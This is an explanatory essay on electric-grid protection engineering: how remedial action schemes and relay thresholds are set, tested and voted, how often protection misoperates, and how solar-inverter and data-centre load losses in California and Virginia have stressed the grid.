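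A computer arms the remedial action scheme (RAS) at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming. *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes a coal-fired station with four 530-megawatt units. Most of its power leaves over three 345-kilovolt lines to the west, and two 230-kilovolt lines connect it to the Wyoming network. After a fault on the western lines, the RAS disconnects generation that the remaining network cannot safely carry. It operates in less than one cycle of the 60 Hz current, or under 17 milliseconds. This speed lets operators send more power over the existing lines.

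Engineers planned all of the scheme's actions beforehand from studies of several grid conditions, according to *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021). The computer calculates arming levels for each credible type and location of fault, then applies scaling factors that depend on which equipment is out of service. People therefore approve the method, and the computer uses it to calculate the levels at a given moment.

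In the simplified station, suppose an outage elsewhere reduces what one line can carry from 1,000 to 800 megawatts. A computer using this method would lower the arming level to 800. With the station at full output, it would also have to select three generators to disconnect instead of two, since disconnecting two would leave 900 megawatts on the line. It could adjust as soon as the outage appeared in its data, whereas an operator would have to notice the outage and look up the new limit. But if the data wrongly showed the line at full capacity, the computer would keep the old level with no sign of trouble.

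Some arming conditions are much simpler. *Wide Area Special Protection* describes a scheme that engineers added when a generating unit's capacity was increasing by 120 megawatts. Studies showed that losing two units at the higher output could overload the lines between California and Oregon and bring regional frequency slightly below 59.75 Hz. If two units fail while running at the higher level, the scheme disconnects 120 megawatts of customers, equal to the added capacity. That figure comes from a study of one upgrade, so a further upgrade would require a new calculation.

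### Testing, repair and retirement

During a functional test, the owner feeds the scheme known conditions and checks that it detects them, makes the right decision and sends the right commands in time. The test uses the settings and logic that are in service. Since a full rehearsal might mean disconnecting real generators or customers, the owner may test the scheme in segments. For instance, engineers can check that a flow measurement reaches the controller and produces the correct output, while a separate maintenance standard covers the relay that takes the measurement. A correct operation during a real event also counts as a test, but only for the segments that operated.

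The first six-year tests are due by 1 January 2027. Some regions used to require tests every year or two, and NERC describes the longer interval as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk from undiscovered defects. It still classes a failure to test as a high-risk violation, a rating it gives to none of the standard's other eight requirements.

After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, the owner has 120 days to establish whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had any harmful side effects. The coordinator receives the results only if the analysis finds a deficiency. The owner then has six months to submit a corrective plan, so about ten months can pass between a failure and a plan to fix it. PRC-012-2 sets no deadline for the repair. The plan contains a timetable, which the owner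 may revise after notifying the coordinator. Operators can restrict power flows until the work is finished, which gives the owner a financial reason to finish it quickly.

An owner who wants to retire a RAS must put it through the same review as a new scheme, because the grid may depend on it. The file is shorter and usually only has to show that the grid performs acceptably without the scheme. If the example station gained a third line of the same capacity, losing any one line would still leave 2,000 megawatts of capacity for 1,500 megawatts of output. The owner could then make a good case for retirement, but the study would also have to consider periods when one of the three lines was out for maintenance.

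A scheme that nobody proposes to retire can stay in service indefinitely. The grid operator MISO asked FERC to add a renewal requirement to the five-yearly evaluation, so that permission could lapse if nobody argued for keeping the scheme. FERC saw no reliability reason for it, because each evaluation already has to confirm that the scheme is effective, identify changes or justify its retirement. A late evaluation violates PRC-012-2 but does not take the scheme out of service.

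### What can go wrong between reviews

The five-yearly evaluation is a planning study and does not include a new inspection of the equipment. Between evaluations, a scheme's effect can change even if nobody modifies it. If a RAS disconnects a group of neighbourhoods and their demand grows, each operation will disconnect more load than the coordinator approved. NERC warns that an inadvertent operation could then disconnect so much load that other equipment exceeds its ratings. Other changes can cause a scheme to disconnect too little. Planning coordinators may evaluate a scheme early when the grid changes materially, but the standard does not require them to.

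A hardware defect that appears just after a functional test could also go undetected for nearly six years, or twelve in a limited impact scheme, unless an alarm or a real event exposes it. NERC's guidance calls for alarms on communication channels, which should reveal many such defects sooner.

Some near misses receive little scrutiny. According to Henneberg and Erwin, if one half of a duplicated scheme fails and the other half works well enough, the event does not count as an incorrect operation. If a scheme fails to arm but no triggering event follows, it has not officially failed to operate, so the 120-day analysis never begins. Neither case harms the grid, but the same defect could cause harm the next time.

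Both design tests also cover only one faulty component at a time, not a mistaken study or an error that engineers have copied into every controller. The Jim Bridger scheme has two separate systems with three controllers each, which protects it well against a broken controller. But if all six ran the same faulty calculation, they would all produce the same wrong arming level.

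## Setting thresholds when missed and false actions both do harm

A protection scheme can act at the wrong moment even if every part of it works, because engineers have to choose the measurement at which it acts. A sensitive setting will sometimes disconnect healthy equipment, which is a failure of security, and a cautious one will sometimes leave a fault in place, which is a failure of dependability. NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009) also counts acting too slowly as a failure of dependability and acting faster than designed as a failure of security.

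In one of NERC's examples, a relay fails to trip, and the delay before backup relays act makes the loss of a nearby generator inevitable. A false trip removes equipment unnecessarily, but it usually doesn't prolong the fault. Major disturbances have involved both kinds of failure.

The two qualities conflict because some faults produce the same readings as normal load. Suppose the heaviest normal load brings a line's apparent impedance down to 50 ohms, while faults produce readings from 5 to 60 ohms, depending on how much the tree or the ground resists the current. A relay set to trip below 45 ohms never trips on normal load, but it misses faults that read 45 ohms or more. If engineers raise the setting to 60 ohms, the relay catches every fault but also trips under heavy normal load. A reading of 55 ohms could come from a fault or from heavy load, so no setting avoids both errors.

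More information can improve both dependability and security. For instance, a relay might compare the currents at the two ends of the line, which differ much more during a fault on the line than under heavy load. The readings for the two conditions usually still overlap somewhat, though, and according to a 2007 white paper from the relay manufacturer SEL, a system cannot have maximum dependability and maximum security at the same time.

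### The cost threshold

How sure a device should be before it acts depends on what each error costs. Let R be the probability that the emergency is real, given what the device has measured. Acting does harm C_false if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − R) × C_false. Waiting does harm C_miss if the emergency is real, so its expected cost is R × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

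R × C_miss > (1 − R) × C_false

which rearranges to

R > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed emergency and a false action do equal harm, the device should act when an emergency is more likely than not. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false action, the device should act when the probability of an emergency is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. Just above that threshold, about 99 actions in 100 will be false, but acting still does less expected harm than not acting.

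C_miss covers only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a backup relay will clear the same fault 0.4 seconds later, a miss by the first relay causes only the damage done during the delay and the disconnection of extra equipment. Good backup therefore lets engineers set the first relay to trip less readily.

Engineers apply this reasoning, explicitly or not, when they choose a relay's setting; ordinary relays don't calculate R themselves. The cost of a miss is hard to estimate when it might include a cascade. If the true ratio of costs is 10 rather than 100, the threshold should be 9 percent; if it is 1,000, the threshold should be 0.1 percent.

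Protection engineers have traditionally favoured dependability, partly because the grid can usually lose one line without harm. *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010) reports that false trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one in 18 months of one utility's records. That ratio fits a preference for dependability but doesn't prove the settings were right, since a relay has many more opportunities to trip falsely than to miss a real fault.

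The harm from a false action also changes during the day. Losing a healthy line matters little when its neighbours are lightly loaded, but may start a cascade when they are heavily loaded. Badayos and Mazur (2012), at Virginia Tech, presented a scheme in which relays trip normally while the grid is in a safe state. When the grid is under stress, the relays vote on whether to trip, which makes a false trip less likely but a missed one more likely.

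### Voting between devices

Suppose each device misses a real emergency with probability p = 0.02 and acts falsely with probability q = 0.01, and the devices fail independently. In a one-of-two arrangement, either device can start the action, so a miss requires both to fail, with probability p². A false action requires only one error, with probability 1 − (1 − q)², or nearly 2q. In a two-of-two arrangement, both devices must agree, so the probability of a miss rises to nearly 2p and that of a false action falls to q². A two-of-three arrangement acts when any two devices agree, so it misses if at least two of them miss, with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Replacing p with q in this formula gives the probability of a false action.

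The last column of the table assumes that one in 10,000 disturbances is a real emergency, that a false action does 1 unit of harm, and that a miss does 100.

| Arrangement | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false action | Expected harm per 10,000 disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| One device | 0.02 | 0.01 | 102 |
| One-of-two | 0.0004 | 0.0199 | 199 |
| Two-of-two | 0.0396 | 0.0001 | 5 |
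| Two-of-three | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 3 |

The single device is right at least 98 percent of the time, but it does slightly more harm than having no device. It acts falsely about 100 times for each emergency it catches, so R is about 0.97 percent when it acts, just below the 0.99 percent threshold. Adding a second device that can act alone nearly doubles the harm.

The ranking changes if emergencies are common. If one disturbance in ten were real, one-of-two would cause 219 units of harm and two-of-two would cause 3,961. Engineers therefore need to know how often emergencies occur as well as how accurate the devices are. The same applies to classifiers that screen an AI agent's tool calls. Two-of-three performs best whether emergencies are rare or common, but it requires a third device.

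### When devices fail together

Real devices share causes of failure. Suppose a tenth of each device's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as an engineer entering the same wrong line rating in each. The chance of a shared miss is then 0.002, and adding devices can't reduce it. Two-of-three now misses with probability 0.003 instead of 0.0012, and acts falsely with probability 0.0012 instead of 0.0003. This makes false actions only 8 times rarer than with one device, down from 34 times. One-of-two now makes misses about 9 times rarer, down from 50 times.

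Schweitzer and colleagues, engineers at SEL, used fault trees to estimate this effect for transmission lines. A fault tree combines the failure rates of individual components into a rate for the whole scheme. They counted a scheme as unavailable if it could not clear a fault within 0.1 second. The table converts their results into hours and years.

| Line protection | Hours a year unable to clear a fault in time | Average years between false trips |
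|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme | 22 | 43 |
| Two full schemes, either can trip | 1.5 | 37 |
| Two-of-three voting | 1.4 | 1,090 |
| Two full schemes, with shared failures | 10 | 36 |
| Two-of-three voting, with shared failures | 10 | 510 |
| Two-of-three voting, with shared failures and thorough testing | 2.3 | 1,140 |

Shared failures make the voting scheme 7.3 times less dependable, so it is only about twice as dependable as the basic scheme, but it keeps much more of its security. Without shared failures, breakers account for almost all of the remaining 1.4 hours, because voting among relays cannot clear a fault if the breaker is stuck.

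These results depend heavily on estimates. When shared failures are included, about 85 percent of the voting scheme's unavailability comes from one input, the rate of settings and design errors common to all the relays. Schweitzer and colleagues assumed that this rate was half that of ordinary settings errors and that careful review would cut it by 90 percent, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

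Some utilities buy relays from two manufacturers so that one defect cannot disable both relays. SEL's fault trees show no benefit, because its engineers assumed that people make more settings mistakes with two unfamiliar products than with one. SEL has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its engineers are right that a second brand doesn't help if someone enters the same wrong number in both relays.

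Owners can also introduce shared failures by sharing equipment to save money. If two of the three voting schemes use the same battery, communication channel and measuring transformers, unavailability rises from 1.4 to 13 hours, even without a common settings error. SEL's engineers estimated that the relays, engineering and wiring cost about $21,000 for the basic scheme and $50,000 for voting, but they left out the cost of extra batteries, channels and transformers.

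### Time delay as a third setting

Waiting can also help a device distinguish real emergencies from false signals. Many false signals last only a few milliseconds, so a relay that acts only when the condition persists will ignore them. The delay does little harm if the emergency develops slowly, but a great deal if a generator is about to lose step with the grid.

Delays also let engineers coordinate relays so that the one nearest the fault acts first. Suppose power flows from substation A through B to C, and lightning strikes the line between B and C. Relays at A and B both measure the surge. The relay at B trips in 0.03 seconds, and its breaker opens 0.05 seconds later. The relay at A is set to wait 0.4 seconds for faults beyond B, so it resets when the current drops, and customers at B keep their power. If the breaker at B sticks, the relay at A trips after its delay, and customers at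 B lose power too.

The delay at A must cover the operating time of B's relay and breaker, the reset time of A's relay, and a margin for timing errors. If every relay in a long chain waited for the next one, those nearest the power station would be the slowest. Engineers avoid this by making each relay trip at once for faults on most of its own line and wait only for faults near the far end or beyond.

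If the critical clearing time were 0.25 seconds, a delay of 0.4 seconds would still be too long, and the owner would need a second fast scheme at B rather than backup from A. According to NERC, backup relays also have more difficulty detecting a fault the further they are from it, and some remote relays may trip only after others have done so, or not at all. NERC also describes relays that automatically shorten their backup delay if the communication channel between the ends of a line fails, to make up for the lost fast protection.

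### Load shedding in stages

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) combines thresholds, delays and size limits. The table shows the stages for larger utilities in New York, New England, Ontario and the Maritime provinces. They come from PRC-006-NPCC-2, the northeastern version of NERC's standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*.

| Stage | Frequency threshold | Minimum relay delay | Total operating time | Share of the utility's load disconnected | Running total |
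|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 6.5–7.5% | 6.5–7.5% |
| 2 | 59.3 Hz | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 6.5–7.5% | 13.5–14.5% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 6.5–7.5% | 20.5–21.5% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 6.5–7.5% | 27.5–28.5% |
| 5 | 59.5 Hz | 0.10 s | 10 s | 2–3% | 29.5–31.5% |

The stages let the scheme match its response to a shortage of unknown size. Suppose a grid with H = 4 seconds suddenly loses 7 percent of its generation. The formula for the initial fall gives a drop of about 0.53 Hz per second. The scheme disconnects the first block of customers 0.3 seconds after frequency passes 59.5 Hz, when frequency has reached 59.34 Hz. If that block is 7 percent of load, supply and demand balance again and the fall stops just above the second threshold.

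Frequency might then stay at 59.34 Hz, which is too high to trigger stage 2 but too low for turbines to tolerate for long. Stage 5 covers this case with the same threshold as stage 1 but a 10-second delay, which gives governors time to restore frequency first. If they can't, stage 5 disconnects a little more load.

With half the inertia, the same loss makes frequency fall twice as fast. By the time the first block disconnects, frequency has fallen to 59.19 Hz, past the second threshold, so a second block follows even though one was enough. A longer delay on stage 2 would prevent this, but it would be dangerous in a larger shortage. If the low-inertia grid lost 20 percent of its generation, frequency would fall by 3 Hz per second and pass all four fast thresholds before the first customers were disconnected. Each extra tenth of a second of delay would let frequency fall another 0.3 Hz.

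Regions have settled on different compromises:

- SERC, the reliability organisation for the southeastern United States, requires thresholds to be 0.2 to 0.5 Hz apart, with a delay of at least 0.1 second.
- The main western plan, WECC's *Off-Nominal Frequency Load Shedding Plan* (2011), waits until 59.1 Hz and can disconnect 31.1 percent of load in five fast blocks. A northwestern variant starts at 59.3 Hz and disconnects 28 percent.
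- Western Australia's 50 Hz grid has five stages of 15 percent each, starting at 48.75 Hz, according to AEMO's *Under Frequency Load Shedding Requirements* (2023). Together they could disconnect three quarters of the load.

Load shedding must also finish before generators disconnect to prevent damage. Under the western plan, generators should stay connected for at least 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz and 7.5 seconds at 57.8 Hz. In the northeast, if an older generator would disconnect too early, someone must arrange to shed extra load roughly equal to its average output.

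UFLS relays can also act falsely. If a substation loses its supply, its customers' motors keep turning for a moment and generate a voltage whose frequency falls as they slow down. This falling frequency can trigger a relay just as a shortage across the whole grid would. Engineers therefore block the relay below a set voltage, since coasting motors typically sustain only about 70 percent of normal voltage. If they set that threshold too high, it will also block the relay during a real emergency that lowers voltage. The western plan doesn't allow blocking at 80 percent of normal voltage or above.

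### The danger of shedding too much

In the low-inertia example, shedding the unnecessary second block leaves the grid with 7 percent too much generation. Without governor response, frequency would rise from 59.19 to 61.8 Hz in about 2.5 seconds. Generators disconnect at high frequency as well as low, so too much shedding can cause a new shortage after many customers have already lost power.

PRC-006-5, the continent-wide version of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, therefore requires planners to test for both errors. At least every five years, they must simulate shortages of up to 25 percent. Frequency must stay between 58 and 61.8 Hz, and the limits tighten over time. The western plan also includes an automatic correction that reconnects 2.3 percent of load within a quarter of a second if frequency reaches 60.9 Hz, and smaller amounts more slowly at 60.7 and 60.5 Hz.

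Voltage is harder to control. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and equipment that supported voltage for the disconnected customers may stay on, so voltage rises. High voltage, especially at low frequency, can overheat the magnetic cores of generators and transformers. Disconnecting customers far from the missing generation can also overload the lines in between.

WECC's *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026) found that frequency met the standard in all twelve of its simulations. In five of them, though, high voltage pushed as many as seven generators past the limits on voltage relative to frequency. The model may exaggerate this problem because it left out the automatic controls of most equipment that could have lowered voltage. The frequency results also call for some caution, because the first runs failed from voltage collapse, and some finished only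 after engineers corrected the model and spread the generator losses over time. The engineers argued, reasonably, that so many generators would not all fail at the same instant.

The share of load that relays will disconnect also differs from the percentage in the plan. Utilities calculate the planned percentages at peak demand, but each circuit's share of load changes with the hour and season, and small utilities have too few circuits to divide the load finely. WECC found that relays in the northern half of the western grid covered 27 percent of load in a summer case and 25 percent in a spring case, compared with almost 30 percent in the design. In the southern half, they covered 49 and 45 percent, compared with 35 percent in the design. Automatic load shedding also did not prevent Chile's national blackout in February 2025.

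## How often grid protection misoperates, and why

Owners of protection equipment on the western North American grid reported 1,223 operations and 53 misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). Dividing misoperations by operations gives a misoperation rate of 4.3 percent. This rate is not the chance that a relay will fail in an emergency, because most misoperations are unnecessary trips and the calculation leaves out how long equipment has been in service without acting.

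### What counts as a misoperation

NERC defines a misoperation as the failure of a "composite protection system" to operate as intended. A composite protection system is all the equipment that protects one line, generator or other element, so, as with a duplicated RAS, a failed relay does not count if its duplicate acts on time. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) summarizes the definition's six categories, which consist of three errors that can each happen with or without a fault.

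| Error | Example during a fault | Example without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to trip | A short circuit continues until backup relays clear it | Relays leave a generator connected after it loses its magnetic field |
| Slow trip | Relays clear a short circuit later than designed | Relays disconnect that generator too late |
| Unnecessary trip | Relays disconnect a healthy line because of a fault on its neighbour | Relays disconnect a line when nothing is wrong |

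*NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category and that most misoperations involved line protection. The western figures fit this pattern. Only six of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. If the rest were nearly all unnecessary trips, they outnumbered those six by about eight to one, compared with the five to one that Schweitzer and colleagues reported for one utility.

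WECC considers those six more serious than unnecessary trips, because the fault lasts longer than the protection system is designed to allow and more distant relays have to clear it. A typical quarter has fewer than six. WECC still rated the quarter's protection performance green, its favourable rating, because the indicator depends on the overall rate.

### What the rate leaves out

Dividing errors by the number of operations makes some sense for errors during faults, since a stormy season gives relays more chances to make them. It makes less sense for trips in calm weather, which could happen at any hour of the year, so the two kinds of error need different denominators.

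The natural denominator for failures and slow trips during faults is the number of faults that relays should have cleared. If all 1,170 correct operations in the western quarter were responses to faults, protection failed or acted slowly in six of 1,176 cases, or about 0.5 percent. This is a rough estimate, because some operations had other triggers and several protection systems can operate for one fault.

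For unnecessary trips, a rate based on time in service is more informative. If the other 47 misoperations had come from a hypothetical 10,000 protection systems, each system would have tripped unnecessarily about once every 53 years. With 1,000 systems, it would have been about once every five years. The misoperation rate would be 4.3 percent in both cases.

The rate can also rise while protection improves. Suppose a utility has 10 misoperations in 200 operations in a stormy year, then 8 in 100 in a calm one. Its rate rises from 5 to 8 percent although it made fewer errors. ReliabilityFirst, which covers much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic regions, likewise has higher rates in the first and last quarters of the year, when protection operates less often. Lightning and vegetation, for instance, cause fewer outages in the last quarter.

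Differences between voltage levels are harder to dismiss. In the ReliabilityFirst region, 138-kilovolt equipment had the most misoperations from 2020 to 2024, but its annual misoperation rate was among the lowest, at 4.4 to 9.7 percent. At 500 and 765 kilovolts, rates ranged from about 12 to 30 percent. ReliabilityFirst says these higher rates are not a large concern because there are few misoperations at those voltages. But those lines typically carry much more power, so each error can do more damage.

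NERC and the regional bodies have introduced an impact score that reflects the voltage, the category of misoperation, its cause and the type of equipment. In one 2024 case, protection failed to disconnect a 345-kilovolt generator during a fault because staff who had worked on the equipment had made a mistake. The case scored 0.94, well above the 0.6 that ReliabilityFirst wants its average score to fall below. The ordinary misoperation rate counts it the same as a brief, harmless loss of a lightly loaded line.

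### Recent figures

The regional figures have mostly improved.

| Region | Period | Result | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 2024 | 4.55% | Lowest in five years |
| West | Last quarter of 2025 | 4.3% | Favourable, by WECC's rating |
| Midwest | 2024 | Nearly 6% | Lowest in six years; similar rate projected for 2025 |
| ReliabilityFirst | 2024 | 133 misoperations | Down from 277 in 2016 |

WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) gives the western annual figure, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives the midwestern one. Because the regions differ in weather and equipment, the table is more useful for tracking each region's trend than for judging which region has the best protection.

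Misoperations are more common in serious events than in routine ones. Of the 60 transmission-related events NERC counted in 2024, 34 (57 percent) involved a misoperation, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*. In 2023, 46 of 70 (66 percent) did. These shares do not establish that misoperations caused the events. An unnecessary trip can turn a minor fault into a reportable event, but a severe disturbance also gives more relays a chance to misoperate.

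### Why relays misoperate

Settings errors caused 41 percent of western misoperations in 2024, and relay failures caused 14 percent. Settings errors increased by nearly 60 percent from 2023, even though the overall rate fell. In the last quarter of 2025, settings errors caused 17 of the 53 misoperations, relay failures caused 11, and "as-left" errors caused 10. An as-left error is a mistake that remains after construction or maintenance, such as an open test switch, a wrong connection or settings loaded into the wrong relay.

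The balance is different in ReliabilityFirst's data for 2020 to 2024, where equipment caused 44 percent of misoperations and human error caused 39 percent. Human error here includes as-left errors and mistakes in settings, logic and design. The cause of the remaining 17 percent was unknown or unclassified. A settings error may also begin with an inaccurate model of the grid, if the engineer calculates the setting correctly from wrong data.

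Misoperations of unknown cause are likely to recur, because nobody has found and repaired the fault. ReliabilityFirst says that operators often rush equipment back into service before engineers have diagnosed the problem. Some owners also fail to update their reports once they find the cause, so the reported share with unknown cause may be somewhat too high. NERC (2026) planned to publish a first annual report for protection engineers by the end of 2026, examining individual misoperations in detail.

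### Hidden failures

Some defects have no effect until another event exposes them. Phadke and Thorp, in *Expose Hidden Failures to Prevent Cascading Outages* (1996), called these hidden failures. They defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly disconnect equipment as a direct result of another switching event. A defect that trips a line as soon as it appears does not count, because operators notice it at once.

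In the chain of substations A, B and C, the relay at A should wait 0.4 seconds before tripping for a fault beyond B. Suppose its timer sticks in the finished position.

1. Under normal load, nothing happens. The relay trips only if it detects a fault and the timer has finished, and there is no fault.
2. If lightning strikes the line between A and B, the relay trips immediately. It should do that anyway, so the operation looks correct.
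3. If lightning strikes between B and C, the relay at B trips as designed. The relay at A also detects the fault, and the stuck timer lets it trip without waiting.
4. The grid has now lost two lines instead of one. Power moves to other lines, where the change may expose another defect.

The timer's position matters only for faults beyond B, so ordinary operation does not reveal that it is stuck. Phadke, Thorp and their colleagues defined a defect's region of vulnerability as the area where a fault would expose that defect. A relay with such a defect can have a long record of correct operations if no fault has occurred in that region.

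Hidden failures can be rare in each relay and still matter to the grid. Suppose a fault lies within the regions of vulnerability of ten relays, and each relay has a 0.5 percent chance of containing the relevant defect. If the defects are independent, the chance that at least one relay will trip wrongly is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

The sequences that lead to a large cascade are too rare to study with ordinary simulation. *Anatomy of Power System Disturbances* (Thorp, Phadke and colleagues, 1998) addresses this with importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. For example, a cascade that needs two independent hidden failures, each with a probability of 0.001, would appear about once in a million ordinary simulations. If engineers raise each probability to 0.1, it appears about once in 100. They then multiply that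 rate by (0.001/0.1)², or 1/10,000, to recover the original one in a million. The method saves computing time, but the accuracy of the estimate still depends on how well engineers know the real probability of each hidden failure.

Regular testing can find a stuck timer before a fault exposes it, if the test checks the delay. But testing requires people to open switches and change connections, so it can create as-left errors, many of which are themselves hidden failures. A hidden failure enters the misoperation statistics only after something exposes it, so a low misoperation rate does not show how many defects remain hidden.

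### The record of remedial action schemes

None of these rates measures the performance of remedial action schemes (RAS). PRC-004, the NERC standard under which owners review their relay operations, excludes RAS. Under PRC-012-2, reliability coordinators receive an owner's analysis only if it finds a deficiency. From these analyses they could count failures but not calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of correct operations.

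*Industry Experience with Special Protection Schemes* (Anderson and LeReverend, 1996) reported an older international survey by the engineering bodies IEEE and CIGRE. "Special protection scheme" was the usual term for a RAS at the time. The survey covered 111 schemes, of which about 22 percent disconnected generators and 11 percent disconnected customers. Others separated parts of the grid or controlled turbines. A later IEEE survey (Madani and colleagues, 2010) used the broader category of "system integrity protection schemes", so the results are not directly comparable. Neither survey is a good guide to how a particular scheme will perform today, because designs, equipment and maintenance differ so much.

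A scheme's own history rarely settles the question either. If a RAS has acted correctly all ten times its trigger occurred, its true chance of failure could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it works at least 99 percent of the time would require 299 correct operations in a row. At two operations a year, that would take about 150 years, during which the grid would change many times.

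Engineers therefore depend on functional tests and on estimates for individual components. If a scheme develops defects at a rate of λ per year and only a test every T years can find them, the chance that it is defective at a random moment is roughly λT/2, as long as the result is small. At one defect per 100 scheme-years, a six-year test interval gives 3 percent, and the twelve-year interval for limited impact schemes gives 6 percent. These figures would be lower if alarms or real operations revealed some defects sooner, and higher if tests missed some.

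### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

Large numbers of devices acting together in response to the same fault can also cause serious trouble. On 16 August 2016, smoke and flames from the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused repeated faults on transmission lines. Relays cleared the faults normally, but nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation stopped supplying the grid during the largest event, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

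Inverters, which convert a solar panel's direct current into alternating current, caused the loss. About 700 megawatts disconnected because inverters misread the frequency. They were set to trip almost instantly at 57 Hz, but the western grid's actual frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz.

A fault can shift the timing of the voltage wave abruptly without changing the speed of the generators. An inverter that estimates frequency from a very short stretch of the wave may mistake this shift for a drop in frequency. For a shift of Δφ degrees measured over T seconds, the error is

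Δf = Δφ / (360 × T)

If the wave is delayed by 20 degrees and the inverter measures over one cycle, or 1/60 of a second, it reads 56.7 Hz instead of 60 Hz, an error of 3.3 Hz, and trips. Over six cycles, the same delay would produce a reading of 59.44 Hz, an error of only 0.56 Hz. Measuring for longer or waiting before tripping would therefore prevent the false trip.

Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that were designed to stop producing current while voltage was low, so correcting the frequency error did not solve the whole problem. In October 2017, another California wildfire led to the loss of about 900 megawatts of solar generation. NERC's report found no false frequency trips, but many inverters still stopped supplying current or tripped for other reasons.

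Duplicate inverters, or a vote among several devices, would not have helped much in 2016 if every device had used the same measurement method. A defect that would cost one solar plant a few minutes of income became a problem for the whole grid because manufacturers had built it into the inverters at many plants.

### Data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). Automatic equipment tried to restore the line, encountered the fault again and eventually left the line off. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes six faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one normally, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid.

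The data centres had moved to their own backup power. Their batteries and generators protect computers from even brief voltage dips. Some sites also count the dips, and after three within about a minute they move to backup and stay there until someone reconnects them. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach. It makes sense for one site, since repeated dips may mean that the grid supply is unreliable, and automatically reconnecting a line is also reasonable, since many faults are temporary. In Virginia, each attempt to reconnect the line produced another dip, which added to the counts at many sites.

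A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage, as excessive load shedding does. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that, according to NERC, planners had traditionally prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale. The 2024 event did not raise frequency to a dangerous level, but operators had to lower the voltage afterwards.

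Under the cost threshold for protection, a data centre has good reason to act on weak evidence, because an unnecessary move to backup does it little harm, while a missed emergency could interrupt its computers. But a threshold based only on harm to the site leaves out the effect on the grid, which is negligible when one 50-megawatt site disconnects and serious when 60 disconnect together. Settings that are reasonable for each site can therefore combine to endanger the grid.

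### The NERC alert and a larger loss

NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) reports that by April 2026 NERC had analysed numerous losses of computing load in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and that planning studies had predicted none of them. The American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's *2026 State of Reliability* lists two losses above 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many above 100 megawatts.

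NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that these losses happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They include:

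- collecting the settings of each site's protection and backup power, and using them in simulations
- reviewing a site again when its settings change, it grows or its purpose changes
- testing new sites with voltage 10 percent above and below normal, where possible
- installing recorders that show how each site responds to a disturbance
- working with data centres to keep them connected through faults, within the limits of their equipment

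Grid companies had to reply to the alert by 3 August, but they did not have to take the actions in it and faced no penalty for declining. The alert also went to grid companies, although many of the relevant settings belong to their customers.

On 22 July, before those replies were due, Virginia had a much larger event. A conductor pulled free from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because improperly tightened bolts had caused it to overheat. Wharton (2026) and the local utility, Dominion, presented a preliminary timeline in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

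| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | Relays open the line; it reconnects and trips again |
| 7:56:25–7:56:30 | Both ends reconnect and trip again |
| 7:56:33 | About 2,970 MW of data-centre demand moves to backup |
| 7:57:25–7:57:30 | Both ends reconnect, trip and stay open |
| 7:57:40 | About 1,099 MW more moves to backup |

The two waves add up to more than the estimated total of about 3,800 megawatts, so the figures may change. PJM, the regional grid operator, attributed the second wave to high voltage after the first. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while automatic controls and operators lowered the voltage. Data centres returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

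Relays cleared the original fault and every failed reconnection in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Wharton reported no relay misoperations. An event like this adds correct operations but no misoperations, so the largest load loss of its kind in PJM's history would slightly lower the misoperation rate.

PJM said the data centres were disconnecting too early and compared them to solar inverters with overly sensitive settings. In September, PJM (2026) proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected during normally cleared faults, with a transition plan for existing sites. FERC had ordered NERC in July to submit its first mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026. These standards will cover connection requirements and data for simulations, but NERC does not expect to set minimum requirements for staying connected until 2027.

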